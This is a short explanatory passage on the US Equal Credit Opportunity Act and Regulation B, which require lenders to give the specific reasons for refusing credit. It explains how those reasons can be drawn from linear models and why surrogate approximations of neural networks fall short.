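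In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, entitle people to the specific principal reasons why a lender refused them credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that lenders can't avoid this duty by saying their model is too complex to explain. An agency can withdraw guidance like this, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

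Regulation B doesn't prescribe a type of model or a single way of choosing the reasons. One acceptable method in its official commentary is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. For a linear model in which a higher score is better, these are the features with the most negative values of wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), which is also SHAP's formula for independent features. A lender with a small linear SVM can therefore get the reasons directly from the model's calculation.

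The commentary also says that the reasons must be factors that the scoring system actually used. A lender with a neural network can't meet this requirement with an approximation that predicts the network's decisions from different features, as ProPublica's model may have done with COMPAS. The lender may use the network, but it needs an explanation method that correctly identifies the factors the network used.
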